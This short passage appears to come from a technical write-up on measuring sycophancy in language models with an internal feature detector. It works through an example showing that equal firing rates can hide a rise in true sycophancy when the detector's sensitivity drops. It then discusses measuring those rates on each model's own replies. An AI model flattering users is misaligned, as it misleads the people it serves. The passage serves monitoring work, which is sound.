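Suppose a sycophancy feature fires on 5% of all replies in both an old and a new model, and in both it fires on 1% of the replies that aren't sycophantic. In the old model it fires on 80% of sycophantic replies, so the real rate of sycophancy is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 5%. In the new model it fires on only 50% of them, so the real rate is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 8%. Sycophancy has increased by more than half, even though the feature fires equally often in both models.

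The comparison also depends on which text the models process. If both read the same conversations, the firing rates show whether they recognize sycophancy equally often. If each writes its own replies to the same prompts, the rates show how often each model is sycophantic, which is what a safety team wants to know. But the replies also differ in other ways, such as length and style, so the team has to measure $r$ and $f$ on each model's own replies.
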